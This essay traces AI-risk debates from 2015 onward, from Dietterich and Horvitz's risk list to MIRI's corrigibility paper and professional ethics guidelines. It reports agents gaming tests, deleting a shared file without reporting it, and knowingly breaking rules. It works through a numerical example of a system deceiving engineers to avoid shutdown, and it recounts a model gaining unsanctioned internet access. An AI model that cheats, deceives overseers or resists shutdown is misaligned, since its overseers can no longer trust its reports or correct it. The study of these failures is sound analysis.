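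Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It did so by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it finished without filing a report. Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

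Of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The large gap between Google's two models suggests that developers can reduce cheating, though even the best model still cheated occasionally.

AISI's cybersecurity tests give some idea of why agents cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models took banned shortcuts and, when asked afterwards, said this was wrong less than half the time. Some models knew the rules they were breaking. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Anthropic's Claude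 Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

A system needs to infer people's intentions, as the car example shows, but that isn't enough to make it behave well. In 2015, Dietterich and Horvitz blamed humans who "failed to correctly instruct" the system, and expected a machine that understood people's intentions to behave better. These models were given an explicit rule, showed that they understood it, and broke it anyway.

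Low rates for agents that work alone may also understate the problem in teams. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents that saw it still cheated, so a monitor that catches one cheat may not stop the next. Vaid's tasks offered an easy way to cheat and Gray Swan's were different, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But Vaid changed only what the agents saw, which is good evidence that the example spread the behaviour.

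### From three risks to five

The list kept changing during 2015. Oregon State University's *EECS's Tom Dietterich at the Forefront of AI Dialog* (2015) quotes a February article from the website Digital Trends, which reported that Dietterich saw the three biggest risks as bugs, cyberattacks and "user interface issues", and that these applied to any other software too. The third risk had been the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem weeks earlier.

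A user interface is how a person tells a machine what to do and sees what it is doing. Dietterich may have meant the same problem in plainer words, since communication has failed when a car takes a passenger's request too literally. But designers fix interfaces with clearer screens and warnings, and a car designed only to minimize travel time would still drive at 125 mph with a better screen. The February version made the problem sound more routine than it is. That fits Dietterich's general view that "Smart software is first of all, software," which he expressed at a conference in September, according to FedScoop.

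In October, Dietterich and Horvitz brought back the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem and added shared autonomy and socioeconomic impacts. They did not explain why. Neither added topic was new to them. The 2009 panel had wanted research on handing control smoothly between people and machines, and Dietterich had discussed both topics with GiveWell in April 2014. They also wrote the October article for computing researchers, whom they urged to work on these problems. They were most likely giving this audience a fuller account of what they already thought.

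In shared autonomy, control passes back and forth between a person and a machine. The handover is dangerous because a person who hasn't been paying close attention lacks a detailed picture of the situation and may decide badly. AAAI's leaders cited airline accidents in which pilots took over from autopilots, and gave China Airlines Flight 006 in a footnote. In 1985 the Boeing 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated until the captain disconnected it, and the aircraft then rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered control.

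Dietterich and Horvitz suggested that AI could help by predicting when a person will need to take over and giving them the necessary information in time. But Dietterich had told GiveWell that the main challenge for a machine that consults people about difficult decisions is recognising which decisions are difficult. A car that is supposed to ask for directions needs the same ability. Dietterich was working on the problem by giving machines models of their own competence.

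The socioeconomic risks concern jobs and the distribution of wealth. In the video, Dietterich asked whether a very small part of the population would control AI systems and take all the financial benefit. The article went further and attributed the growing gap between economic output per person and median wages at least partly to AI-based automation. That was a bold claim for 2015, and its only cited source on the subject was *The Second Machine Age*, a popular book by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. In the United States, the gap had been widening for decades before businesses used much AI.

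Computer scientists can work on bugs, attacks, literal-mindedness and handovers. AAAI's leaders wrote that current research was already addressing all four, though they wanted more of it. They expected no technical fix for the fifth risk, inequality, which they left to economic policy.

### Loss of control

The five risks did not include loss of control. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in October that computer scientists should keep investigating it, but they thought the danger was slight and distant, and they considered near-term problems more important. Horvitz had been blunter in January. According to the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, he said of the idea that people might lose control of AI, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

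Their doubts were mainly about the intelligence explosion, which they thought ran counter to what computer scientists know about the limits of algorithms. Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, mocked the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction by imagining researchers piling up a substance called "Smartonium" until they had enough for it to explode. He had made a more practical argument to GiveWell, that memory limits would keep a system's abilities from growing exponentially. His example was CALO, a digital assistant that the US military funded in the 2000s, which could run for only about a week before it filled its disks. That is weak evidence about later systems, whose designers could add storage or make them discard data. Dietterich did not rule out a chain reaction entirely, however.

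The October article also described a danger that requires no intelligence explosion. Someone might give an autonomous system control of machines that synthesise biologically active molecules, a large share of the financial markets, or major weapons. Without careful human oversight and failsafe mechanisms, such a system could be especially dangerous, and it "would not need to be particularly intelligent". The article therefore called for deeper study of how people might lose control of AI systems, even temporarily, and, if the risk proved significant, for safety practices to address it.

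Loss of control was less distinct from the nearer risks than the list implied. Dietterich and Horvitz described many stories about out-of-control superintelligences as variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. If so, the failure they wanted researchers to fix soon and the one they thought remote have the same source, and differ mainly in how much power the machine has. Gray Swan now lists its test for cheating under "Loss of control", which it counts as a catastrophic risk.

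## How did this differ from what existential-risk organisations were saying?

On 12 January 2015, two weeks before Dietterich and Horvitz published their list of three risks, FLI released an open letter that both men had signed. Participants at the Puerto Rico conference had discussed a draft. The leaders of AAAI and the existential-risk organisations wanted much of the same research. They disagreed about whether a very capable machine would pose a familiar engineering problem or a new kind of problem, and about how much attention a remote danger deserves.

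### The open letter

AAAI printed the letter in its quarterly, AI Magazine, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In this short, mild letter, the signatories wrote that AI could bring huge benefits, perhaps an end to disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making it robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned "potential pitfalls" but did not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

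The mild wording probably made it easier for people with very different opinions to sign. AAAI reproduced the earliest names in the order they signed, starting with Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI. Further down are Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had led the revival of neural networks, and then Musk, Price, Bostrom, Hawking and Yudkowsky. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the magazine went to press.

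A signature therefore showed support for a kind of research, but was weak evidence of how likely the signatory thought a catastrophe was. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained later in January in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future* that many of his colleagues had signed to support avoiding pitfalls, but the press took the letter's phrase about AI systems doing what we want as an admission that researchers might be creating something uncontrollable.

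### The research priorities

The details are in a longer document with the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), which AI Magazine also printed. Daniel Dewey was a research fellow at FHI who worked on machine superintelligence. The first half deals with short-term priorities in economics, law, ethics and computer science. The three authors divided the computer science into four headings:

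- **Verification** means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. ("Did I build the system right?")
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its requirements doesn't behave badly anyway. ("Did I build the right system?")
- **Security** means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means keeping the ability to intervene once the system is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

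They illustrated the difference between verification and validity with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designer tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, but it can also empty its own container, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. An engineer could prove that this robot meets its requirement perfectly, even though the requirement itself is mistaken. No proof can rule out such mistakes in general, since nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check a requirement against.

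The headings closely match the January list. Verification deals with software errors, security with cyberattacks, and validity with the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem. Control, in this half of the document, is mostly about handing a vehicle or a weapon back to a person. Dietterich and Horvitz added this to their own list in October.

The second half applies the same headings to systems that could surpass people at most mental tasks. Engineers might want to verify a system that rewrites itself many times, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way of using one formal system to verify another that is equally powerful. Nobody could write out all of human values as a requirement, and a very capable system that earns rewards might seize control of the reward signal. The security section considers "containers" for AI systems whose goals might be wrong, treating the system itself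 as the potential attacker. The control section points out that a system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off or altered. The January list includes nothing like this last problem.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark presented their agenda as a natural continuation of AAAI's 2008–09 panel, and quoted the panel's request for work to define "intelligence explosion". In a later copy (2016), they thanked Dietterich, Horvitz and Selman, among others, for feedback. They also said people had called their agenda "anti-AI", which they vigorously denied.

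### MIRI at the AAAI conference

AAAI's 2015 conference, held that month, also included work by MIRI researchers. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the reasons it would normally have to resist. Three of the four authors worked at MIRI and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, at FHI. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) had announced in October that the conference's AI and Ethics workshop had accepted the paper. The workshops took place in Austin on 25 and 26 January. On the second day, the Computing Community Consortium posted the statement by Dietterich and Horvitz.

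Accepting a workshop paper does not commit AAAI to its conclusions, but the acceptance, the letter and the acknowledgements make it hard to see the two groups as hostile camps. People in both groups read each other's work and agreed with much of it.

The table compares the main differences. The column on Bostrom is partly a reconstruction because, as Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) pointed out, he did not set out his argument for existential risk formally. As context for the row on evidence, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described the arguments about shared sub-goals as "primarily philosophical" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, although they found those arguments compelling and one of them had helped write *Corrigibility*.

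| | Dietterich and Horvitz, January 2015 | Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of harm | Bugs, attackers, and systems that take instructions literally | The same, plus capable systems with a reason to resist correction | A superintelligence with the wrong goal, which gathers resources and resists correction |
| Scale | Accidents and attacks, some of them deadly | From single accidents to a possible threat to humanity | Existential catastrophe |
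| Timing | Now or soon | Short term and long term | Unknown date, but perhaps very fast once it begins |
| Evidence | Past software failures and existing malware | Engineering experience for the short term, mostly argument for the long term | Mostly philosophical argument |
| Remedy | Better testing, monitoring and security; systems that infer intentions and ask people | Research on verification, validity, security and control | Get the goal right before the system is too strong to correct |

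The most important difference is that Dietterich and Horvitz expected people to notice failures and fix them, whereas Bostrom thought people might not get the chance with a superintelligence.

### Does great capability change the problem?

Dietterich and Horvitz regarded many stories about superintelligence as variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice, so their remedy for the car, inferring what people intend and asking when necessary, should work for a superintelligence too. On their account, more capability ought to help, because a cleverer machine should be better at both.

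Bostrom and MIRI largely agreed about the problem but doubted the proposed solution. Soares and colleagues observed that when engineers find a bug in a present-day system, they can stop it and change it however they like. This works because the system can't interfere. A system as intelligent as a person might be able to, and Bostrom had already explained why it would have a reason to protect its present goal. Understanding people better doesn't remove that reason, because the system may know that its programmers meant to give it a different goal and still pursue the one it has. Yudkowsky and Soares still argue this way in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page that accompanies their book, where they compare AI systems to drivers who have different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

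Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy is a good test of the two arguments. The AI eventually works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would do this best. If it follows Dietterich and Horvitz's advice, it asks him first, he is horrified, and it drops the idea. But this works only if the AI's goal is already to do what the sponsor meant. If its goal is to maximise his measured happiness, it has a reason to hide the plan, because it can predict that he would refuse and the engineers would then rewrite its goal.

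The engineers could add a shutdown button and reward the system for obeying it. Soares and colleagues analysed this idea mathematically, and a version of their simplest model with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose the system expects to produce 100 units of happiness if it keeps running. If it behaves openly, there is a 50% chance that the engineers will press the button. By deceiving them, at a cost of 5 units, it can cut that chance to 10%. It receives a reward, *r*, for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Its expected scores are:

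behave openly: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *r* = 50 + 0.5*r*

deceive the engineers: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × *r* = 85.5 + 0.1*r*

Deception scores higher whenever *r* is below 88.75. The engineers could offer a bigger reward, but then the system may prefer to be shut down. If it can give up 5 units to alarm the engineers and raise the chance that they press the button to 90%, it will do so whenever *r* is above 101.25. Soares and colleagues warned that such a system might cause harm on purpose to get itself switched off.

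There is a safe range between the two limits, but it shrinks as manipulation gets cheaper, and a more capable system would presumably find manipulation cheaper:

| Cost of manipulating the engineers | Rewards at which the system leaves the button alone |
|---|---|
| 40 | 10 to 110 |
| 20 | 55 to 105 |
| 5 | 88.75 to 101.25 |
| 1 | 97.75 to 100.25 |

A reward of 60 would be enough for the clumsy systems in the first two rows but not for the skilled ones in the last two. A reward of exactly 100 is safe in every row. But if the engineers choose 100 and the system then thinks of the electrodes, which would produce 1,000 units, the values change. With 5 still deducted for manipulation, behaving openly is now worth 550 and deceiving the engineers about 906. The system's goal and reward are the same, but the idea has given it a strong reason to deceive them that it didn't have before. This is a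 small example of Bostrom's treacherous turn, and it supports his claim that good behaviour in a weaker system is poor evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

A reward that rose automatically with whatever the system could otherwise achieve would solve this case by making the system indifferent to the button. But an indifferent system has no reason to repair the button if it breaks, or to make sure that any new system it builds has one. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that would do both, shut down when told to, avoid preventing or provoking the order, and otherwise do its normal job. They knew of no design that met all these conditions, and called the problem "wide-open".

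Dietterich and Horvitz could fairly reply that the machine they proposed would be unsure what people want, rather than having a fixed goal, and would treat an attempt to stop it as useful information. This is a better design, but Soares and colleagues had noticed a gap in it. Such a system accepts correction only on matters its designers left open. For example, engineers might make the system uncertain about many things but specify that the right outcome is whatever gives people the most inner satisfaction. It would then investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

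Dietterich and Horvitz were therefore probably right about where many of these failures start. That doesn't mean people can repair them all in the same way, and on this point MIRI's argument seems stronger. Its weakness is that it assumes a system that judges every action by one consistent goal. Nobody writes such a goal into today's language models, and they misbehave in much messier ways than such a system would. On the other hand, models knowingly broke rules in AISI's 2026 tests, which counts against the expectation that machines would behave well once they understood what people wanted.

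### Computational complexity

Dietterich and Horvitz based their doubts about an intelligence explosion on computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If machines could improve only slowly, the danger would be more manageable, because people would have time to learn from weaker systems.

A standard example is 3-SAT, which 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explained with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about 1,000 possible settings, and a few hundred switches have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

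A proposed answer to 3-SAT is easy to check. Problems with this property form the class NP, and 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the problems that have fast methods, and whether P equals NP is the most famous open question in the field. Most experts think the two classes differ.

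In his 2015 essay, Dietterich wrote that virtually all interesting reasoning problems, from game strategy to proving theorems, are at least as hard as this. Littman made a similar claim about the problems we associate with human intelligence, and concluded that an intelligence explosion "demonstrably violates" what computer scientists know. (He also gave factoring large numbers as an example of an NP-complete problem, which nobody has shown it to be.)

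The argument has some force against the idea that an intelligence explosion will happen simply because computers keep getting faster. If every extra switch doubles the work, a computer that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more switches, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

But the theory is about worst cases. If P and NP differ, no method can solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly and exactly, but many puzzles may still be easy. For example, a fast method exists if each rule involves only two switches. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) uses this example against a later attempt to prove that human-level AI is out of reach. That attempt showed that some learning problems are intractable, but not that learning to behave like a human is one of them.

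A good approximate answer is also often enough. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is a notoriously hard problem of this type, but *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

More importantly, people face the same limits. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that humans almost certainly can't solve NP-complete problems quickly either, because otherwise they should be able to factor enormous numbers. Littman agreed that people get by with rough mental models. "By and large, we cheat," he wrote. This weakens his conclusion, because a machine could outperform people by using better rough models. Computers have long beaten the best human players at chess, which is hard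 in the relevant sense.

Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had also signed the open letter, made the case more carefully in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He accepted that AI gets round many worst cases with heuristics, or rules of thumb, but argued that heuristics have limits too and that some problems can't be solved by any intelligence, even approximately. That is true, but a superintelligence doesn't have to solve every problem. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replied that plenty of solvable problems remain at every level of difficulty.

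Walsh had better arguments elsewhere in the paper. He pointed out that a system can be excellent at a task without being good at improving itself, and that in 2016 people still made every improvement to deep learning. Returns may also diminish. If each generation of AI gains only half as much as the one before, the total gain is limited no matter how many generations there are. These are good reasons to doubt runaway growth, but they are less reassuring about control. Walsh still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and people could lose control of a system far more capable than they were, even if it had stopped improving.

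### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Dietterich's essay left more room for an intelligence explosion than the October article did. He listed four steps that a system would have to repeat:

1. Run experiments on the world.
2. Discover simplifying structures that get round the intractability of reasoning.
3. Design new algorithms and hardware that use those structures.
4. Give its new creations the autonomy and resources to do the same.

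He wrote that an intelligence explosion would not occur unless systems could keep making the discoveries in the second step, "or unless our current understanding of computational complexity is incorrect".

In October 2026 part of that understanding turned out to be wrong. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of switches, *n*. An OpenAI model disproved it with an algorithm whose running time, according to Aaronson (2026), grows roughly like exp(*n*/√log *n*). Because √log *n* keeps growing, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, but extremely slowly. Ignoring constant factors, a puzzle with a million switches has an exponent of about 270,000 instead of a million, which is still far too large to solve in practice. The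 exponent would not fall to a tenth of *n* until the puzzle had about 10⁴³ switches.

The algorithm is even less practical than these figures suggest. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the better of its two versions tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store. P versus NP also remains open, because the new running time still grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. Popular AI (2026) explained in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result provides no general shortcut for difficult problems.

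Mathematically, the refutation hardly affects the argument about an intelligence explosion. Many results that assumed the hypothesis lose their support, but anyone who relied on complexity in 2015 can still appeal to the belief that P and NP differ, although that belief was never enough, for the reasons already given.

How the proof came about matters more, because an AI model found a simplifying structure in one of the most closely studied problems in computer science, the kind of discovery Dietterich's second step requires. He thought explosions depended on systems doing this repeatedly, and 许 reported that AI companies had solved hundreds of mathematical problems in a short time. Dietterich also thought humans must understand such discoveries before devoting large resources to using them. Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable. Although the proof-checking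 program Lean had already verified the result, he, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT had to produce a clearer version before the release.

Practical obstacles could prevent an intelligence explosion. New chips still take time and money to build, as Littman pointed out, and most knowledge outside mathematics depends on experiments, which can be slow. But the size of these obstacles is uncertain, and they don't prove that an explosion is impossible.

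### "Very small and far in the future"

Dietterich and Horvitz judged the risk of losing control of AI to be "very small and far in the future", and urged their colleagues to concentrate on nearer problems. The risk being small and the risk being distant are separate reasons, and the first is weaker than it sounds.

Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more damage a failure could do, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He was criticising a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", but his principle applies to the 2015 article too.

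Price used commercial aviation as a comparison. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one for every ten million flights. He suggested this as a very rough upper limit on the risk we should accept from an AI that could wipe out our species. Even at this limit, which may look absurdly strict, a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, not counting future generations. At one in a thousand, which many people would call very small, the average is eight million deaths. Dietterich and Horvitz gave no figure, so a reader can't tell whether their "very small" was anywhere near small enough.

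Price's principle is a test of whether to take a danger seriously, and Dietterich and Horvitz took the danger from superintelligence seriously enough to call for research on it. Whether to give it priority also depends on what extra work would achieve. In 2015 researchers could test a driverless car or a hospital program, but superintelligence didn't exist yet, so they couldn't test it. This is a respectable reason for putting most of the effort into near-term problems, and arguably a better one than Dietterich and Horvitz gave, but it wouldn't justify neglecting the long-term work.

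Russell and colleagues asked for less than Price's arithmetic might suggest. They compared long-term safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though most houses never burn down. By this reasoning, a modest investment is justified as long as the risk isn't negligible. The comparison slightly overstates the case for the research, because insurers know how often houses burn and pay out when they do, while nobody knows the odds of losing control of AI, and the research might fail.

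A standard objection to this reasoning is that if a large enough disaster justifies attention at any probability, people could demand money for every imaginable catastrophe. Price partly answers this by giving weight to expert warnings. Many leading AI researchers had issued such warnings by 2023, but fewer had in 2015, when his principle would have been harder to apply. Horvitz worried that fear might delay useful AI in hospitals, which would also be a real harm, though people can usually recover from a delay and can't recover from extinction.

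Waiting until a danger is close makes sense only if the work can then be finished quickly. Russell and colleagues recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Soares and colleagues wanted reliable ways to correct AI systems before anyone built one that could resist correction, and that work has been slow. At an AAAI workshop in Singapore in January 2026, Nayebi (2026) still started from the conditions that Soares and colleagues had set out in Austin eleven years earlier.

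### Timing and control in 2026

"Far in the future" has held up less well than "very small". Walsh estimated that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, which put it around 2050. Ten years after his estimate, AI models are answering questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. They aren't yet superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, but in mathematics they look close.

The evidence on control is more mixed. Dietterich argued in 2015 that people could prevent an intelligence explosion by limiting the resources that a new system receives. He thought this was easy in practice, because engineers do it every day when they test new devices. But OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, failed to do it, at least briefly. It disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a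 research model gained limited access to the internet.

The correction worked, however. OpenAI's staff noticed the problem and halted the work for eleven days. The episode is closer to what Dietterich and Horvitz called "temporary losses of control" than to Bostrom's catastrophe. Similarly, AISI found GPT-6 Astra attacking simulated targets without permission, but people could still stop it.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. It can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is much the approach Dietterich recommended, with a shutdown button outside the model, where the model has less chance to interfere with it. But somebody still has to realise that a halt is necessary, and the deceptive system that Soares and colleagues described would try to prevent that. Using the strongest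 models to test the barriers is also risky, because it works only if they report the weaknesses they find.

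## What did other professional bodies say?

Dietterich and Horvitz signed their 2015 statement as individuals, so their list of risks may not have been typical of the field's organisations. Five documents from July 2015 to December 2017 help show whether it was: an open letter, a university report, a society's ethical guidelines, a committee's statement and a very long draft from IEEE. Most give priority to near-term problems, as AAAI's leaders did, but they emphasise different ones, especially weapons that work as intended and unfair automated decisions. The IEEE draft also has a full section on superintelligence.

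### What the societies adopted

Only one of the five was the policy of a whole society. JSAI's *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) grew out of a controversy over a journal cover, not concern about superintelligence. The January 2014 cover of the society's journal showed a female robot holding a broom, with a cable in her back, and critics called the picture sexist. The society then set up an ethics committee. According to JSAI, the committee drafted a code in the first half of 2016, discussed it at the annual meeting in June, took comments online and from ethics specialists, and finished a revised version in December. The board approved it in 2017. The final text doesn't mention sexism or gender.

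USACM's *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017) had narrower backing. USACM was ACM's US Public Policy Council, which had become prominent in earlier disputes over encryption, according to Communications of the ACM. UnBias' *USACM panel on algorithmic transparency and accountability* (2017) names Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, as a co-author of the statement and co-chair of the council's working group on the subject. The council approved the text on 12 January 2017, and ACM's policy committee in Europe did so on 25 May. As the official position of two committees, the statement had more institutional support than a letter from two officers but less than a vote by ACM's governing Council would have given it.

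The letter against autonomous weapons had no official standing, although many signatories had held high office. Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced it at the IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. FLI helped organise it and still hosts it. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations among the signatories. The press release, Robohub's *World's leading AI and Robotics researchers join forces to call for ban* (2015), named six past presidents of AAAI, including Horvitz, as well as Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI. It also printed "member of AAAI" or "member of ACM" beside many names. A hurried reader could have mistaken these labels for endorsements by the societies, but neither had endorsed the letter.

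Most of the signatories were not AI researchers either. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, reported 20,171 signatures, of which 2,981, or about 15%, came from researchers in AI and robotics. That is still far more specialists than contributed to any of the other four documents.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) was the first report of the hundred-year study that Horvitz had proposed in his 2014 memo. The study's standing committee chose the 17 authors, so no society had a vote on the text. But the authors were close to AAAI. Peter Stone, who chaired the group, and two other authors, Milind Tambe and David Parkes, had served on the 2009 panel. Another author was Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist whose book Dietterich and Horvitz had cited on inequality. None of the 17 came from an existential-risk organisation.

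More than a hundred volunteers wrote IEEE's 136-page *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), working in a separate committee for each subject. According to its disclaimers, it is "not a position, or policy statement, or formal report", the members of a committee may not have agreed on its content, and the recommendations are only "candidate" ones. Its status was the easiest for readers to mistake, because IEEE had over 400,000 members and its name and logo make the document look official. IEEE released this version for public comment on 13 December 2016 and a second in December 2017. When parts of IEEE wanted to take a position on AI, they did so separately, as IEEE-USA did in a statement on AI research and regulation.

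### Weapons that work

The signatories of Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gave the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who fit a description and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because a person picks the target. They thought such weapons would be feasible within years, and argued for a ban as follows:

1. If any major military power develops these weapons, others will too, and an arms race is "virtually inevitable".
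2. The weapons need no costly or rare materials, unlike nuclear bombs, so every significant military power will mass-produce them cheaply.
3. They will then reach the black market, and with it terrorists, dictators and warlords.
4. They suit assassination, repression and the killing of a particular ethnic group.
5. Governments should therefore ban offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control" before the race begins.

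The signatories acknowledged the opposing argument that sending machines instead of soldiers reduces casualties for the army that owns them, but replied that this would also make it easier to go to war. They also had a professional motive. They wrote that most AI researchers did not want to build weapons, and that a public backlash against those who did could deprive society of the benefits of AI.

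None of the three risks in the January 2015 statement covers this danger. A quadcopter that hunts down members of an ethnic group does exactly what its owner intended. It may have no bugs and may not have been hacked, and better software would make it more dangerous. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted machines that understand people's intentions, but such machines would not protect against people who intend to murder. Horvitz signed the letter only six months after the statement, so the statement evidently did not list everything that worried him.

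A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to enforce if they need no special materials, because inspectors would struggle to find them. The same face recognition and navigation software is also legal in civilian drones. Selman had made much the same point in Puerto Rico. This difficulty weakens the signatories' comparison of themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. A treaty could still discourage governments from buying autonomous weapons in bulk, but it would do less to stop terrorists, who would not be party to it.

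JSAI also put misuse first. The society acknowledged in the preamble to its guidelines that AI could harm people or conflict with the public interest through "abuse or misuse". It asked members to try to prevent others from using their research to do harm, to warn the public of any danger they found, and to ensure that people who report misuse don't suffer for it.

IEEE's committee on weapons, which included both Russell and Horvitz, took a softer position than the letter. It asked technical organisations to accept that meaningful human control of weapons is good for society, and wanted audit trails, which are records that help investigators work out who or what was responsible for an attack. It also warned that autonomous weapons suit covert, untraceable attacks, and that their speed could escalate a conflict before people could intervene.

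### Bias and accountability

USACM was concerned with computer programs that make or inform decisions about people, for example in education, credit, healthcare and employment. ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017) presented the council's seven principles, which in outline are:

1. **Awareness.** Those who own, design, build or use such a system should know how it might be biased and what harm that could do.
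2. **Access and redress.** Regulators should encourage ways for people to question a decision that harms them and have it put right.
3. **Accountability.** An institution is responsible for the decisions its algorithms make, even if it can't explain in detail how they reached them.
4. **Explanation.** Institutions should try to explain both the procedure an algorithm follows and its particular decisions.
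5. **Data provenance.** Builders should record how they collected the training data and look for biases that the method of collection may have introduced.
6. **Auditability.** Institutions should keep records of models, data and decisions, so that someone can investigate suspected harm.
7. **Validation and testing.** Institutions should test their models rigorously, and routinely check whether they discriminate.

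An invented example shows why ordinary testing isn't enough. A bank trains a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Eighty per cent of applicants in each of two groups, A and B, would repay. But many reliable people in group B have never had a bank loan, and the model rates applicants with short credit histories as less likely to repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
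| Would repay | 7,200 | 800 |
| Would repay, but the model refuses them | 360 (5%) | 240 (30%) |
| Would default | 1,800 | 200 |
| Would default, but the model accepts them | 450 (25%) | 50 (25%) |
| Correct decisions | 91% | 71% |

The model is right about 89% of all applicants, so an engineer who checks only that figure may well approve it. But the model is six times as likely to refuse a reliable applicant in group B as one in group A. Lending to everyone in group B would produce fewer mistakes than using the model, since 80% of them would repay.

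The bank may still prefer the model. Suppose a default costs it five times as much as turning away a good customer. The model's mistakes in group B then cost as much as turning away 490 good customers (240 + 5 × 50), while lending to everyone would cost as much as turning away 1,000 (5 × 200). The bank therefore has no financial reason to return to lending to everyone, and perhaps little reason to pay for better data about a tenth of its applicants.

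This is arguably a case of the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem, since the model optimises what its designers measured and leaves out fairness, which they forgot. But the remedy Dietterich and Horvitz proposed, a machine that asks its user what he or she really meant, doesn't fit, because the user here is the bank. The bank may be satisfied, and the 240 people it wrongly refused never gave the machine an instruction. Bugs, hacking and misunderstood instructions usually hurt the owner too, so the owner wants to fix them, but bias often harms only outsiders, who need rights against the institution.

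Under the principles of redress and accountability, the applicants could challenge their refusals, and the bank could not excuse itself by saying that nobody understands the model. The other principles would make a challenge practical. Records of the training data would show how little the bank knew about group B, and a routine test for discrimination would compare the 5% with the 30%.

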